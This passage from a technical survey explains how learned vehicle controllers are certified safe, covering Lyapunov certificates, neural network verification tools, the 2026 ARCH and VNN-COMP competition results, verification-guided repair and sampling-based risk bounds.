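A car can have a safe plan at every step and still weave from side to side in its lane for the whole journey. To rule this out, a developer has to prove asymptotic stability, which means that a car starting near its target state, such as the centre of the lane with no sideways motion, stays near it and converges to it. Even a controller that recovers only from errors of up to a millimetre meets this requirement, so the developer also has to show how large the region of attraction is, the set of starting states from which the vehicle returns to the target. For most learned controllers nobody can compute this set exactly, so a proof covers a smaller set inside it, the certified region. Many authors call the smaller set the region of attraction as well.

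### A function that falls along every run

The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function $V$, an energy-like number for each state. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, state the conditions for a domain $D$ around the target, which they place at $x = 0$:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every other } x \in D .$$

Take a car that drives along a straight lane at constant speed. Let $e$ be its sideways distance from the centre in metres and $\dot e$ its sideways speed. The controller steers so that the sideways acceleration is $u = -e - 2\dot e$, where the first term pulls the car back and the second damps the motion. A suitable function is

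$$V = 1.5e^2 + e\dot e + 0.5\dot e^2 = e^2 + \tfrac12 (e + \dot e)^2 .$$

The second form shows that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the target. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 3e\dot e + \dot e^2 + (e + \dot e)u = -e^2 - \dot e^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at the target.

Showing that $V$ falls throughout a domain does not certify that domain, because the car may leave it. In the box where $e$ and $\dot e$ both lie between −1 and 1, $V$ falls at every state, but a car at $e = 1$ and $\dot e = 1$ leaves the box at once. A car that starts in a level set $\{V \le c\}$ that fits entirely inside the box stays in that set, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$. $V$ therefore keeps falling towards zero. The largest such level set is $V \le 1/3$, which covers 37% of the box's area.

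If the vehicle model advances in steps, the vehicle could jump past the edge of the domain in one step. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) add a shell around the domain, wide enough that one step from the domain cannot go beyond it. They choose $c$ below the smallest value of $V$ in the shell. A vehicle that starts in the level set cannot land in the shell, because $V$ would have to rise.

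### Cutting the region to fit the lane

The lane-keeping proof assumed that the car can deliver any acceleration the formula outputs. Suppose the car can deliver at most 3 m/s². Over the set $V \le c$, the largest acceleration the formula outputs is $3\sqrt{c}$, so on $V \le 1$ the output never exceeds the limit and the proof still holds.

The set $V \le 1$ nevertheless contains errors of up to 1 m. Suppose the lane leaves only 0.5 m on each side. A car that starts 0.4 m off centre and drifts outwards at 0.7 m/s has $V = 0.77$, so it starts well inside the certified region. $V$ falls from the start and the car returns to the centre, but its error reaches 0.58 m on the way, which takes it out of its lane.

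Because $V$ is never smaller than $e^2$, the set $V \le 0.25$ contains no error above 0.5 m. This set is invariant and lies inside the constraint set, so a vehicle that starts in it stays safe and returns to its target state. The set has a quarter of the area of the original region.

The cut also removes states that were safe. A car that crosses the centre of the lane at a sideways speed of 1.3 m/s gets no further than 0.48 m from it, but the smaller level set only includes sideways speeds up to 0.71 m/s at the centre. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this loss by building the constraints into the function. They add up roughly the squared distance from the target over a whole run, with each term multiplied by a weight that grows without limit towards the edge of the constraint set and is infinite beyond it.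 The sum is finite exactly for those states from which the system converges without violating the constraints. They train a network to approximate a rescaled version of this sum, then verify the network. In two examples, each with two states and circular obstacles, they certified a larger region with the network than with a quadratic function, but their four-state example has no obstacles.

The acceleration limit costs less than the set $V \le 1$ suggests, too. Let $\mathrm{sat}(z)$ be $z$ clipped to the range from −3 to 3, so that the car's actual acceleration is $u = -\mathrm{sat}(e + 2\dot e)$, and consider

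$$W = \tfrac12 \dot e^2 + \int_0^{e + 2\dot e} \mathrm{sat}(z)\, dz, \qquad \dot W = -2u^2 .$$

$W$ never increases, and away from the target it can stay constant only for an instant, so the model car returns to the centre from every state. The certified region for this controller and car is unlimited with $W$ but has an area of 4.4 units with another function.

### Training the controller and the function together

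For a vehicle with complicated dynamics, few engineers could guess either function. Chang and colleagues, who first presented their method in 2019, let a computer search for the function and the controller at the same time. A learner adjusts both to reduce a measure of how badly they break the conditions at $N$ sampled states:

$$L = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \max\{0, -V(x_i)\} + \max\{0, \dot V(x_i)\} \Big) + V(0)^2 .$$

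A value of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the samples. A second program, the falsifier, searches the domain for any state at which $V \le 0$ or $\dot V \ge 0$. If it finds one, that state is added to the samples and the learner continues. If none exists, $V$ is a certificate. Chang and colleagues used the solver dReal as the falsifier. dReal sometimes reports a false violation, which only adds training time, but it never misses a real one.

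The learner needed a good starting controller, so Chang and colleagues used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that engineers compute from a simplified model near the target. They note that in practice the controller is almost always linear, so the neural part of these early results was mainly $V$. *PolarNet* (2026) lists several later methods that use the same loop. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) extended the loop to vehicle models that advance in discrete time steps, with neural networks for both the controller and $V$.

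A proof that the vehicle returns to its target state requires the target to be an equilibrium, so the controller must output the right input there. This simple condition can go unchecked. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published code of the 2019 method violates it in the path-following example. The vehicle follows a circle, which requires a constant steering angle, but the code sets the steering to zero at the target. None of the controllers released with a later method by other researchers met the condition. One of them, for a model with the same dynamics as the lane-keeping car, commands an acceleration of 0.37 when the car is on target and should receive none. A certifier can find this error by evaluating the network once, at the target. Li and colleagues prevent it by designing the network to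 produce the correct input at the target whatever its weights are.

### Larger regions and the evidence for them

Counterexamples help only if the controller nearly works already. When Li and colleagues ran the counterexample stage alone on a cart that balances a pole, it never produced a certificate. Their method, from June 2025, therefore begins with a stage that estimates the region of attraction. It rests on a result by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov, and one function of the kind he described is

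$$W(x_0) = \tanh\Big( a \int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\, dt \Big), \qquad a, p > 0 .$$

The integral adds up the vehicle's distance from the target over the whole run. It is finite if the vehicle converges quickly enough and infinite if the vehicle never returns, so $W$ is below 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside.

A network learns to approximate $W$ while the controller trains. Half of the training states come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from near or beyond its edge. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside the region, because the final region for the cart fills less than 1% of the training box. The box grows during training to include the farthest states that successful runs pass through. The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

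Li and colleagues summarise the results as regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The evidence differs greatly between systems.

| System | States | Size relative to the best earlier method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests on four small systems | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 330 times | Proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 380 times | Search found no counterexample |
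| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 150,000 times | Search found no counterexample |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No earlier result | Search found no counterexample |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | Over a million sampled runs converged |

The largest factor is for a drone whose convergence nobody has proved. This factor is a ratio of six-dimensional volumes, so the region is about seven times wider in each direction. Some of the extra volume may have little practical value, because by the end of training the box for this drone included spin rates of 89 radians per second, or 14 turns per second.

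Every sampled run of the 12-state drone converged, but longer searches still found states at which the function rises, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The cart's controllers passed the test with sampled runs every time after the first stage alone, but they never passed the formal check until the second stage was added, after which they passed both every time.

Li and colleagues also report that their software runs checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal (a later section explains how such checkers work), though the lower figure is closer to 30 according to the times they list. All these comparisons involve two-state systems, for which their software needed about four seconds. For the cart, it took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For the drone in a vertical plane, it spent 58 hours checking a band between $V = 0.2$ and $V = 0.20001$. That check proves that the drone cannot leave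 the set $V \le 0.2$, but not that it approaches the target.

### Functions that are positive by construction

Ledesma Martin and Pauli, in November 2026, reduced the amount that the checker has to prove. Their best network computes

$$V(x) = \tfrac12 \|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

where the design of $G$ guarantees that two different states always have different outputs, at least $\mu$ and at most $\nu$ times as far apart as the states themselves. $V$ is therefore positive away from the target for any weights, and only the condition that it falls remains to be verified. The ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$ also limits how elongated the level sets can be. A rounder level set usually fills more of a square domain before it touches the edge.

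The experiments used a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path at 2 m/s, each with two states. The comparison was the same type of controller trained with a plain quadratic function, which has only three adjustable numbers for two states. Once a function had passed the check on the training box, further checks tested whether the proof could be extended outwards, ring by ring, without retraining. The table gives the average certified area over five training runs.

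| | Pendulum | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the training box | 576 | 36 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 12.1 |
| Structured network | 132 | 13.6 |
| Quadratic function, extended | 324 | 55.8 |
| Structured network, extended | 821 | 24.2 |

On the pendulum, the structured network more than doubled the certified area. On path following, it did slightly better than the quadratic function inside the training box, but the quadratic function did much better outside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalises better beyond the training region for this system. A developer who presents a neural Lyapunov function should therefore also report results for a quadratic one, which takes little effort to try.

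### How to judge a certified region

A set's share of the operating domain is more informative than its volume, which depends on the units and the number of states. If the lane-keeping car must handle errors up to 0.5 m and sideways speeds up to 1 m/s, the set $V \le 0.25$ covers 56% of that domain.

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) report certified regions that cover 72–75% of the domain for a pendulum, 62–64% for a path-following vehicle, 40–42% for a system with three states, and about 5% for a cart and pole with four states. Their implementation of the 2019 method covered 29% of the domain for the pendulum and 44% for path following.

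Part of this decline is geometric. A ball that touches every side of its box fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 1.6% in eight. A share of 5% with four states is therefore better than it looks, because it corresponds to a region about half as wide as the domain in each direction, but 95% of the domain still has no certificate. Developers can also raise the share by choosing a smaller domain, so a certifier should fix the domain first.

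Verification time limits how many states a model can have. With their smallest networks on a graphics processor, Wei and colleagues needed less than a second to verify that $V$ decreases for the pendulum, 13 seconds for the cart, 8 minutes for a six-state drone and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight states. The path-following models have only two states because they assume constant speed and no wheel slip, so a swerve on a wet road requires a larger model.

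Most of these proofs leave out a small area around the target. Both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero there, and a checker that works with bounds cannot distinguish a small negative number from zero. Li and colleagues leave out a level set of $V$, which takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region in their formally verified systems. Their theorem guarantees that the vehicle enters this set in finite time and never leaves it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state that a proof with such a gap does not establish asymptotic stability.

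A gap of a few millimetres is harmless for a car that must stay within half a metre of the centre. A persistent disturbance makes the gap unavoidable, and it can be much larger. Suppose a crosswind adds up to 0.1 m/s² to the lane-keeping car's sideways acceleration. Then $V$ is guaranteed to decrease only where $e^2 + \dot e^2 > 0.02$. The smallest level set that contains the remaining disc is $V \le 0.034$, so the car provably ends up within 19 cm of the centre. In a steady wind of that strength, it settles 10 cm from the centre. Wei and colleagues prove this kind of result for disturbances within a stated bound. In their path-following example, the excluded disc has a radius of 0.2, in metres of distance and radians of heading, and takes up 5% of the certified region.

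Without disturbances, a separate argument can show convergence from inside the excluded ball. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, approximate the closed loop near the target by a linear system, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and calculate how far from the target this function remains valid despite the approximation error. If that distance is large enough, every run that enters the ball converges to the target. In their magnetic levitation example, the ball has a radius of 0.04 and the argument allows a radius of up to 0.062. However, they estimate the approximation error from densely sampled states instead of bounding it everywhere, so this last step is not a proof.

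The certifier also needs to know where the equations of motion came from. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* criticises earlier work for assuming that the dynamics are a neural network, which it says is rarely true of real systems. A network fitted to driving data is convenient because the checker can treat it like the controller, but the proof then applies only to the fitted network. To extend the proof to the car, the developer must bound the difference between the fitted network and the car and add it to the disturbance. If the fitted model of the lane-keeping car predicts sideways acceleration to within 0.1 m/s² everywhere, the crosswind calculation applies unchanged and the guarantee is again 19 cm.

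Hu and colleagues assume that the form of the equations is known and estimate only the coefficients, from 300 measurements in one example and 50 in another. Their conditions require $V$ to fall for every set of coefficients consistent with the data, if the measurement errors are bounded. The guarantee depends on whether the assumed equations contain all the terms that matter, which may be impossible to check from the measurements alone.

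### Manoeuvres outside the open-loop stable region

One might object that a stability requirement forbids some safe manoeuvres. A skilled driver can hold a car in a drift, or reverse at speed and spin the car to face the direction of travel (a J-turn, discussed again in the comparison of simulators with vehicles). In either case, the car would go out of control if the driver held the steering and pedals still.

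But that applies to the open loop, and the certificates in this section concern the closed loop, which can behave very differently. With the steering fixed, a lane-keeping car that drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s goes on drifting, and one that is parallel to the lane but off centre stays off centre. The open-loop region of attraction is therefore the target state alone, and requiring the car to stay inside it would allow no deviation from the target. In closed loop, the car returns to the target from every state in the model. Both examples of Hu and colleagues, a chaotic system and an iron ball held in the air by a magnet, are unstable without control. The checker verified that, with the network in the loop, $V$ falls around both targets.

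The objection is valid when the certificate has the wrong target. A steady drift is an equilibrium with constant speed, slip and rate of turn, so a Lyapunov function can be built around it. A function built around straight driving may rise as the car enters the drift, in which case it cannot be used to prove anything about the manoeuvre. In a J-turn, the car reaches no steady state until the turn is over, so the developer needs a function that measures the distance from a planned motion, or a reach-avoid claim that the car ends up facing forwards without hitting anything.

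Open-loop behaviour also matters when the actuators reach their limits or fail. Li and colleagues trained pendulum controllers under two torque limits, one about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum and one 2% above it. The certified region was 60% smaller under the lower limit. If the motor fails, a pendulum near the upright position falls over, while one that hangs down comes to rest by itself. A certifier should therefore identify the certified states that are unstable without control and test how the vehicle behaves there when an actuator saturates, responds late or stops working.

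## Checking the network and the vehicle model together by computer

To confirm a barrier or Lyapunov function, an inequality involving the network's output must be shown to hold at infinitely many states, which can't be tested one by one. Verification software therefore calculates bounds on the output that hold for a whole box of states at once. It can also use these bounds to track a set of vehicle states through time, which gives a proof without a barrier or Lyapunov function.

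### Bounds on a small network

Suppose a very small network controls the braking car. It reads the speed $v$ and the distance $d$, has two hidden neurons, and outputs the braking $b$:

$$h_1 = \max\{0,\ v - \tfrac{d}{4}\}, \qquad h_2 = \max\{0,\ \tfrac{d}{2} - v - 10\}, \qquad b = h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 .$$

The ReLU function, $\max\{0, z\}$, is among the most common in neural networks. Consider all cars with speeds $v$ from 18 to 20 m/s and distances $d$ from 56 to 64 m. To stop in time at constant braking, a car needs a deceleration of $v^2/(2d)$, which is at most 3.6 m/s² for these cars. The certifier wants to know whether the network always brakes at least that hard.

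Interval arithmetic calculates the smallest and largest value of each quantity in turn:

- The first neuron lies between $18 - 16 = 2$ and $20 - 14 = 6$.
- The second neuron lies between $28 - 20 - 10 = -2$ and $32 - 18 - 10 = 4$ before the ReLU, and between 0 and 4 after it.
- The braking therefore lies between $2 + 0 = 2$ and $6 + 2 = 8$ m/s².

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The network's true output lies between 4 and 6 m/s². The lower bound of 2 combines the first neuron's value at 64 m with the second neuron's value at 56 m, but a car cannot be at both distances at once.

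Linear bound propagation avoids this error by carrying formulas instead of numbers. The first neuron is always positive here, so it equals $v - d/4$. The second is never less than $d/2 - v - 10$. Together they give

$$b \ \ge\ v - \tfrac{d}{4} + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac{d}{2} - v - 10\big) \ =\ \tfrac{v}{2} - 5 \ \ge\ 4 .$$

The distance cancels, which completes the proof. The proof depends on choosing a good lower bound for the second neuron. The bound $h_2 \ge 0$ is also true, but it only gives $b \ge 2$ again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes such bounds automatically by gradient ascent. In deep networks even tuned bounds become loose, because each layer adds error.

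### Splitting the box, and logical solvers

When the bounds are too loose, the software can split the box and treat each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, cutting each of the two ranges into quarters gives 16 pieces, and interval arithmetic alone proves the claim in all of them. For speeds from 18 to 18.5 m/s, for instance, the network provably brakes at 3.25 m/s² or more, while a car at those speeds needs at most 3.1 m/s².

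The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, as with the grids in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For networks with many inputs, tools therefore often split on neurons. In the example, the second neuron is either active ($h_2 = d/2 - v - 10$) or inactive ($h_2 = 0$), and in each case the network is a linear formula that is easy to bound.

Logical solvers start from the same either-or choices. They look for a state in the box at which the network brakes at less than 3.6 m/s². The solver picks a case for one neuron, works out what follows for the others, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the combination of cases that caused the contradiction so that it can skip it elsewhere. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the claim is proved. Other tools encode each choice as a 0-or-1 variable and pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser. Given enough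 time, both methods always reach an answer for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. But 100 neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Following a set of vehicles through time

All of this concerns one decision, but to prove something about a whole drive, the software computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. Like VESPA's verifier for decision trees, the software propagates a set of states through the vehicle model one step at a time, but it has to bound the network's commands over each set instead of reading them off the tree. It must also enclose the motion between decisions, or it could miss a brief violation.

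The computed sets tend to grow even when the true sets shrink. Suppose the car in the example holds its braking for half a second, so that its new speed is $v - b/2$. Faster cars brake harder, so the true range of speeds narrows from 18–20 m/s to 16–17.5 m/s. Interval arithmetic combines the slowest car with the hardest braking and the fastest car with the gentlest. Even with the exact braking range of 4 to 6 m/s², it gives 15 to 18 m/s, twice the true width. The next step starts from this wider set and widens it further. An overestimate of 10% per step compounds to a factor of more than 100 after 50 steps.

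Better tools use sets that preserve the connection between speed and braking. A zonotope expresses every variable as a fixed value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If the same unknown appears in the speed and in the braking, the software can account for the two rising together. A Taylor model expresses each variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting the starting set all slow the growth, but none of them stops it.

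The calculation can end in three ways. If the computed sets stay within the constraint set until the time limit, the claim is proved. If the software finds a starting state from which the modelled vehicle breaks the constraint, the claim is refuted. If the computed sets touch forbidden states but the software finds no such starting state, the claim is undecided, as it was for four of the six CartPole controllers in VESPA. An undecided claim might fail in a very rare case, or it might be true but too hard for the tool to prove.

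### The 2026 ARCH competition

The most direct comparison of tools for the whole loop is a yearly "friendly competition" at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. Some benchmarks contain several separate claims, and only CORA attempted all of them.

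| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time for the cruise-control proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 3.2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 s |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 s |

The tools differ more than the table shows. On a drone with 12 state variables that must climb to a given height, CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. CORA's count also includes a problem in which a cart balances a pole, but only for starting ranges cut to 40% of their specified width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The cart's controller makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, so the overestimate can grow over 500 steps.

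No tool proved the spacecraft-docking claim that the craft obeys a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the speed constraint rather than the dynamics, which are simple.

How a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. One benchmark has two controllers for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

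The verdict also depends on how a tool models the timing of the network's commands. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously instead of holding each command until its next decision. With this model, it refuted a claim about a pendulum that the other three tools had proved. Its result for the attitude control of a rigid body is unclear, because the report's table lists the claim as refuted but the text describes it as verified.

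The competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts barely changed. The clearest progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14. None of the benchmark networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle far larger networks when they need to bound only a single pass, because a closed loop feeds every error back into the network at the next step. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the claims let only a single pixel vary.

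### What the cruise-control proof covers

All four tools proved the cruise-control claim, and none needed more than four seconds. A developer could fairly describe the result as a formally verified neural cruise control. The full claim is much narrower:

- The network has five layers of 20 neurons and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.
- The controlled car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the car in front at 32 to 32.2 m/s.
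- The gap between them is initially 79 to 100 m.
- The front car then slows down at about 2 m/s², which is gentle braking.
- For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 m at its starting speed.

After five seconds the front car is still moving at about 23 m/s. It would take roughly another 11 seconds to stop, and the proof covers none of that time.

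The claim is also easy to satisfy. A controlled car that ignored the car in front and held its speed of 30.2 m/s would satisfy it too. The benchmark's equations give a gap of at least 67 m after five seconds, well above the required 52 m, and the car would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore does not distinguish the network from a controller that never reacts to traffic. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but a certifier would need a longer horizon, harder braking and smaller gaps.

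### Lyapunov conditions in VNN-COMP 2026

A longer horizon takes more steps, which makes the overestimate larger. Lyapunov and barrier conditions avoid this growth because they involve only one step. For these conditions, the software can treat the network, the vehicle model and the certificate as one large network and bound its output once. VNN-COMP compares tools on such single-pass problems, and one of its 2026 benchmarks tests Lyapunov stability.

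The system is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The benchmark uses a trained controller and a trained Lyapunov function $V$ for this drone. It also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network fitted to them, so that the verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. Each of the 80 claims covers a randomly chosen ring of states where $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$.

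Two of the 13 tools in the competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 80 claims, each proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool proved any, though two others found eight or nine of the counterexamples. The time limits averaged about half a minute per claim, so the best tools can now run such checks quickly. But the proofs hold only for the fitted model of the drone, and proofs on 68 random rings do not together certify a region. The 12 refutations mean that the conditions fail somewhere in the states tested. In a similar benchmark with 12 neural safety certificates, three tools proved six and refuted six.

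A proof by software is only as reliable as the software. Ladner and colleagues penalised one established tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN for one and Vibecheck for none, although Vibecheck's developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even the best tools can disagree. On 50 claims about a cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck 17 counterexamples, so they contradicted each other on at least one claim. Neither lost points, probably because the rules allow for rounding by accepting a counterexample that misses the violation by up to 0.0001. A certifier can reduce the risk by running two independent tools and requiring a margin well above the rounding error. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

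### A highway proof with no time limit

A person can also prove the vehicle part by hand, with a program checking each step, and use a numerical tool only for the network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a network that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating on a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

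In the main case, the controlled car follows another car along a single straight lane. The front car may brake at up to $\beta_f$ at any moment, while the rear car can rely on only $\beta_r$. Let $g$ be the distance between the positions of the two cars and $L$ the length of a car. The proof rests on the inequality

$$g + \frac{v_f^2}{2\beta_f} \ >\ L + \frac{v_r^2}{2\beta_r},$$

where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the two speeds. It requires that the rear car could still stop behind the front car if both started braking now. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, with $\beta_f = 8$ and $\beta_r = 6.4$ m/s². The front car stops within 25 m and the rear car within 31.25 m, so $g$ must exceed $L$ by 6.25 m. If the rear car wants to coast until its next decision, up to half a second later, it needs another 10 m. Accelerating requires more still.

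KeYmaera X confirmed that the cars never collide if the rear car starts in a state that satisfies the inequality and takes only permitted actions. The proof represents the braking limits and reaction time as symbols, so it holds for any values that fit the model. It also holds for a journey of any length. It assumes that the rear car has exact measurements of both cars' positions and speeds.

The same formula for permitted actions has two uses. A verifier can search for states that satisfy the inequality but in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If there are none, the network is safe without supervision. A monitor can also use the formula as a safety filter on the road, replacing forbidden actions with braking. In a variant called a shield, the car instead takes the permitted action that the network ranks highest.

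The first network failed the verification. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions of states with a forbidden action. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. Prebet and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting states that satisfied the inequality and had the front car make an emergency stop. The network crashed in 99.6% of these runs. With the monitor or the shield, it never crashed. The cars in front rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

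They therefore trained a second, smaller network in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. By the $3/N$ rule, this puts its crash rate below 0.3% for starting states like those in the test. Yet the verifier found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and simulations started in those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the front car braked hard. The test's random starting states had evidently missed these regions.

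The study also exposed faults in the simulator. In its default configuration, the "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by accelerating towards 15 m/s. For the second network, the simulator produced 221 crashes in which the car had braked fully from the start, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator was advancing the cars in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, the car still crashed when it followed the network's own command.

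### Repairing a controller from a failed proof

A failed proof identifies the states in which the controller may be at fault. VESPA used such states as starting points for retraining, which can change the controller's behaviour everywhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that changes the command only where the proof requires it.

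Their controllers are logic circuits trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are. Each circuit divides the state space into a finite number of cells and outputs one fixed command per cell. The verifier can therefore look up the command instead of bounding it, so only the vehicle's motion adds to the overestimate.

The method, ReachECO, computes the reachable set forward in time until part of it enters a forbidden state. It then searches for a different command that would have avoided the violation. If there is none, because the car is already too close to stop, it goes back one step and tries again with a plan one step longer. It stores the states from which no command helps to avoid searching them again. Two failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment that prevents all the failures and stays close to the original controller.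 The verifier then checks the repaired controller, and the process repeats until the proof succeeds or the method stops without a proof.

In the cruise-control test, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the recoverable states in which the cars were less than 100 m apart and closing. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that the repaired versions never collide. The proofs cover all future time because at some step the computed set fitted inside the previous one, so later steps could add no new states. Repair and proof took 19 seconds on average, and the repair changed the command in 12.6% of the cells. The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

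Kresse and colleagues also worked on the docking task that the ARCH tools had failed to verify. They used a larger starting set and sought to prove safety all the way to docking. They succeeded for their own three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes each. The competition's network remains unproved, so the advance comes from using a type of controller that is easier to check. One of the three had been safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs. Repairing it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and its mean reward went from 3.00 to 3.06. Another had been safe in all 1,000 sampled runs but still needed new commands in five cells before the proof succeeded, and its reward did not change.

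All the test systems have few state variables. For longer tasks, the backward search becomes slow unless the developer can supply some of the unrecoverable states in advance. On a smaller version of the cruise-control test, repair took 163 seconds with no unrecoverable states stored and 3 seconds with all of them stored.

### Does safety cost performance?

Making a trained controller safer can also improve its performance. A controller that crashes when it could have braked loses reward as well as safety, and a repair can improve both. Engineers often assume that a safer controller must perform worse. This is true if the controller already gets the highest possible reward, because any constraint that changes its behaviour can only lower the reward, but trained controllers are seldom that good.

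The cruise-control result fits this explanation because the repairs were concentrated near the edge of the recoverable set, where a wrong command leads to a collision. The highway result also fits. When the front car made an emergency stop, the monitor raised the mean reward from 5.4 to 16.5, and the shielded network also matched the best reward in ordinary traffic. Neither result shows that a monitor can make a well-trained controller safe without lowering its reward, since such a controller has fewer mistakes to correct.

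The results depend heavily on the method of repair. When Kresse and colleagues instead continued training the cruise control for 200,000 steps with a reward based on the safety rule, the reward fell sharply in some runs, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test. Another comparison method, which retrained the controllers on the verifier's counterexamples, reached a proof but changed the command in 97% of the cells, compared with 8% for ReachECO given the same information. The drop in average return that VESPA recorded on CartPole also followed retraining.

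A proof that has to allow for events that rarely or never happen still restricts the controller more than is usually necessary. In a car-steering test, ReachECO changed the commands in some cells that the sampled runs almost never entered, and the original commands there may have been safe. In the highway example, a car that coasts at 20 m/s must keep 16.25 m plus a car length between its position and that of the car in front. If its brakes were certain to be as strong as the other car's, 10 m plus a car length would be enough. The extra 6.25 m reduces the number of cars that fit on the road, even when every brake works perfectly.

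## What sampled simulation runs can establish when no proof is found

A controller that steers by camera has far too many inputs for today's verifiers to follow its closed loop over time. For other vehicles, nobody has equations accurate enough for a verifier. In both cases the certifier can still run the controller in a simulator as a black box. Randomly sampled runs give an upper bound on how often future runs can do worse than those sampled.

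### The worst of N runs

The margin of a run is the smallest value that some safety measure reaches during it, where a negative value means a violation. For the braking car, it is the distance left to the obstacle when the car stops. The tester makes $N$ random runs and notes the smallest margin, $m^*$. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, prove that, with confidence

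$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all runs have a margin below $m^*$.

If at least one of the $N$ sampled runs is among the worst share $\varepsilon$ of all possible runs, then at most a share $\varepsilon$ of possible runs can do worse than $m^*$. The bound fails only if all $N$ sampled runs miss this group, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

| Share of runs that may do worse | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence | Time for 95% at five minutes a run |
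|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 10 days |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 28 years |

These counts do not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. They match the zero-failure bound used earlier for test runs, but the margin makes the result more informative. If 299 stops all leave a margin of at least 1.3 m, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of stops leave less. If the worst run overshoots by 0.4 m, the tester can say with the same confidence that at most 1% of stops overshoot by more, but not how much more.

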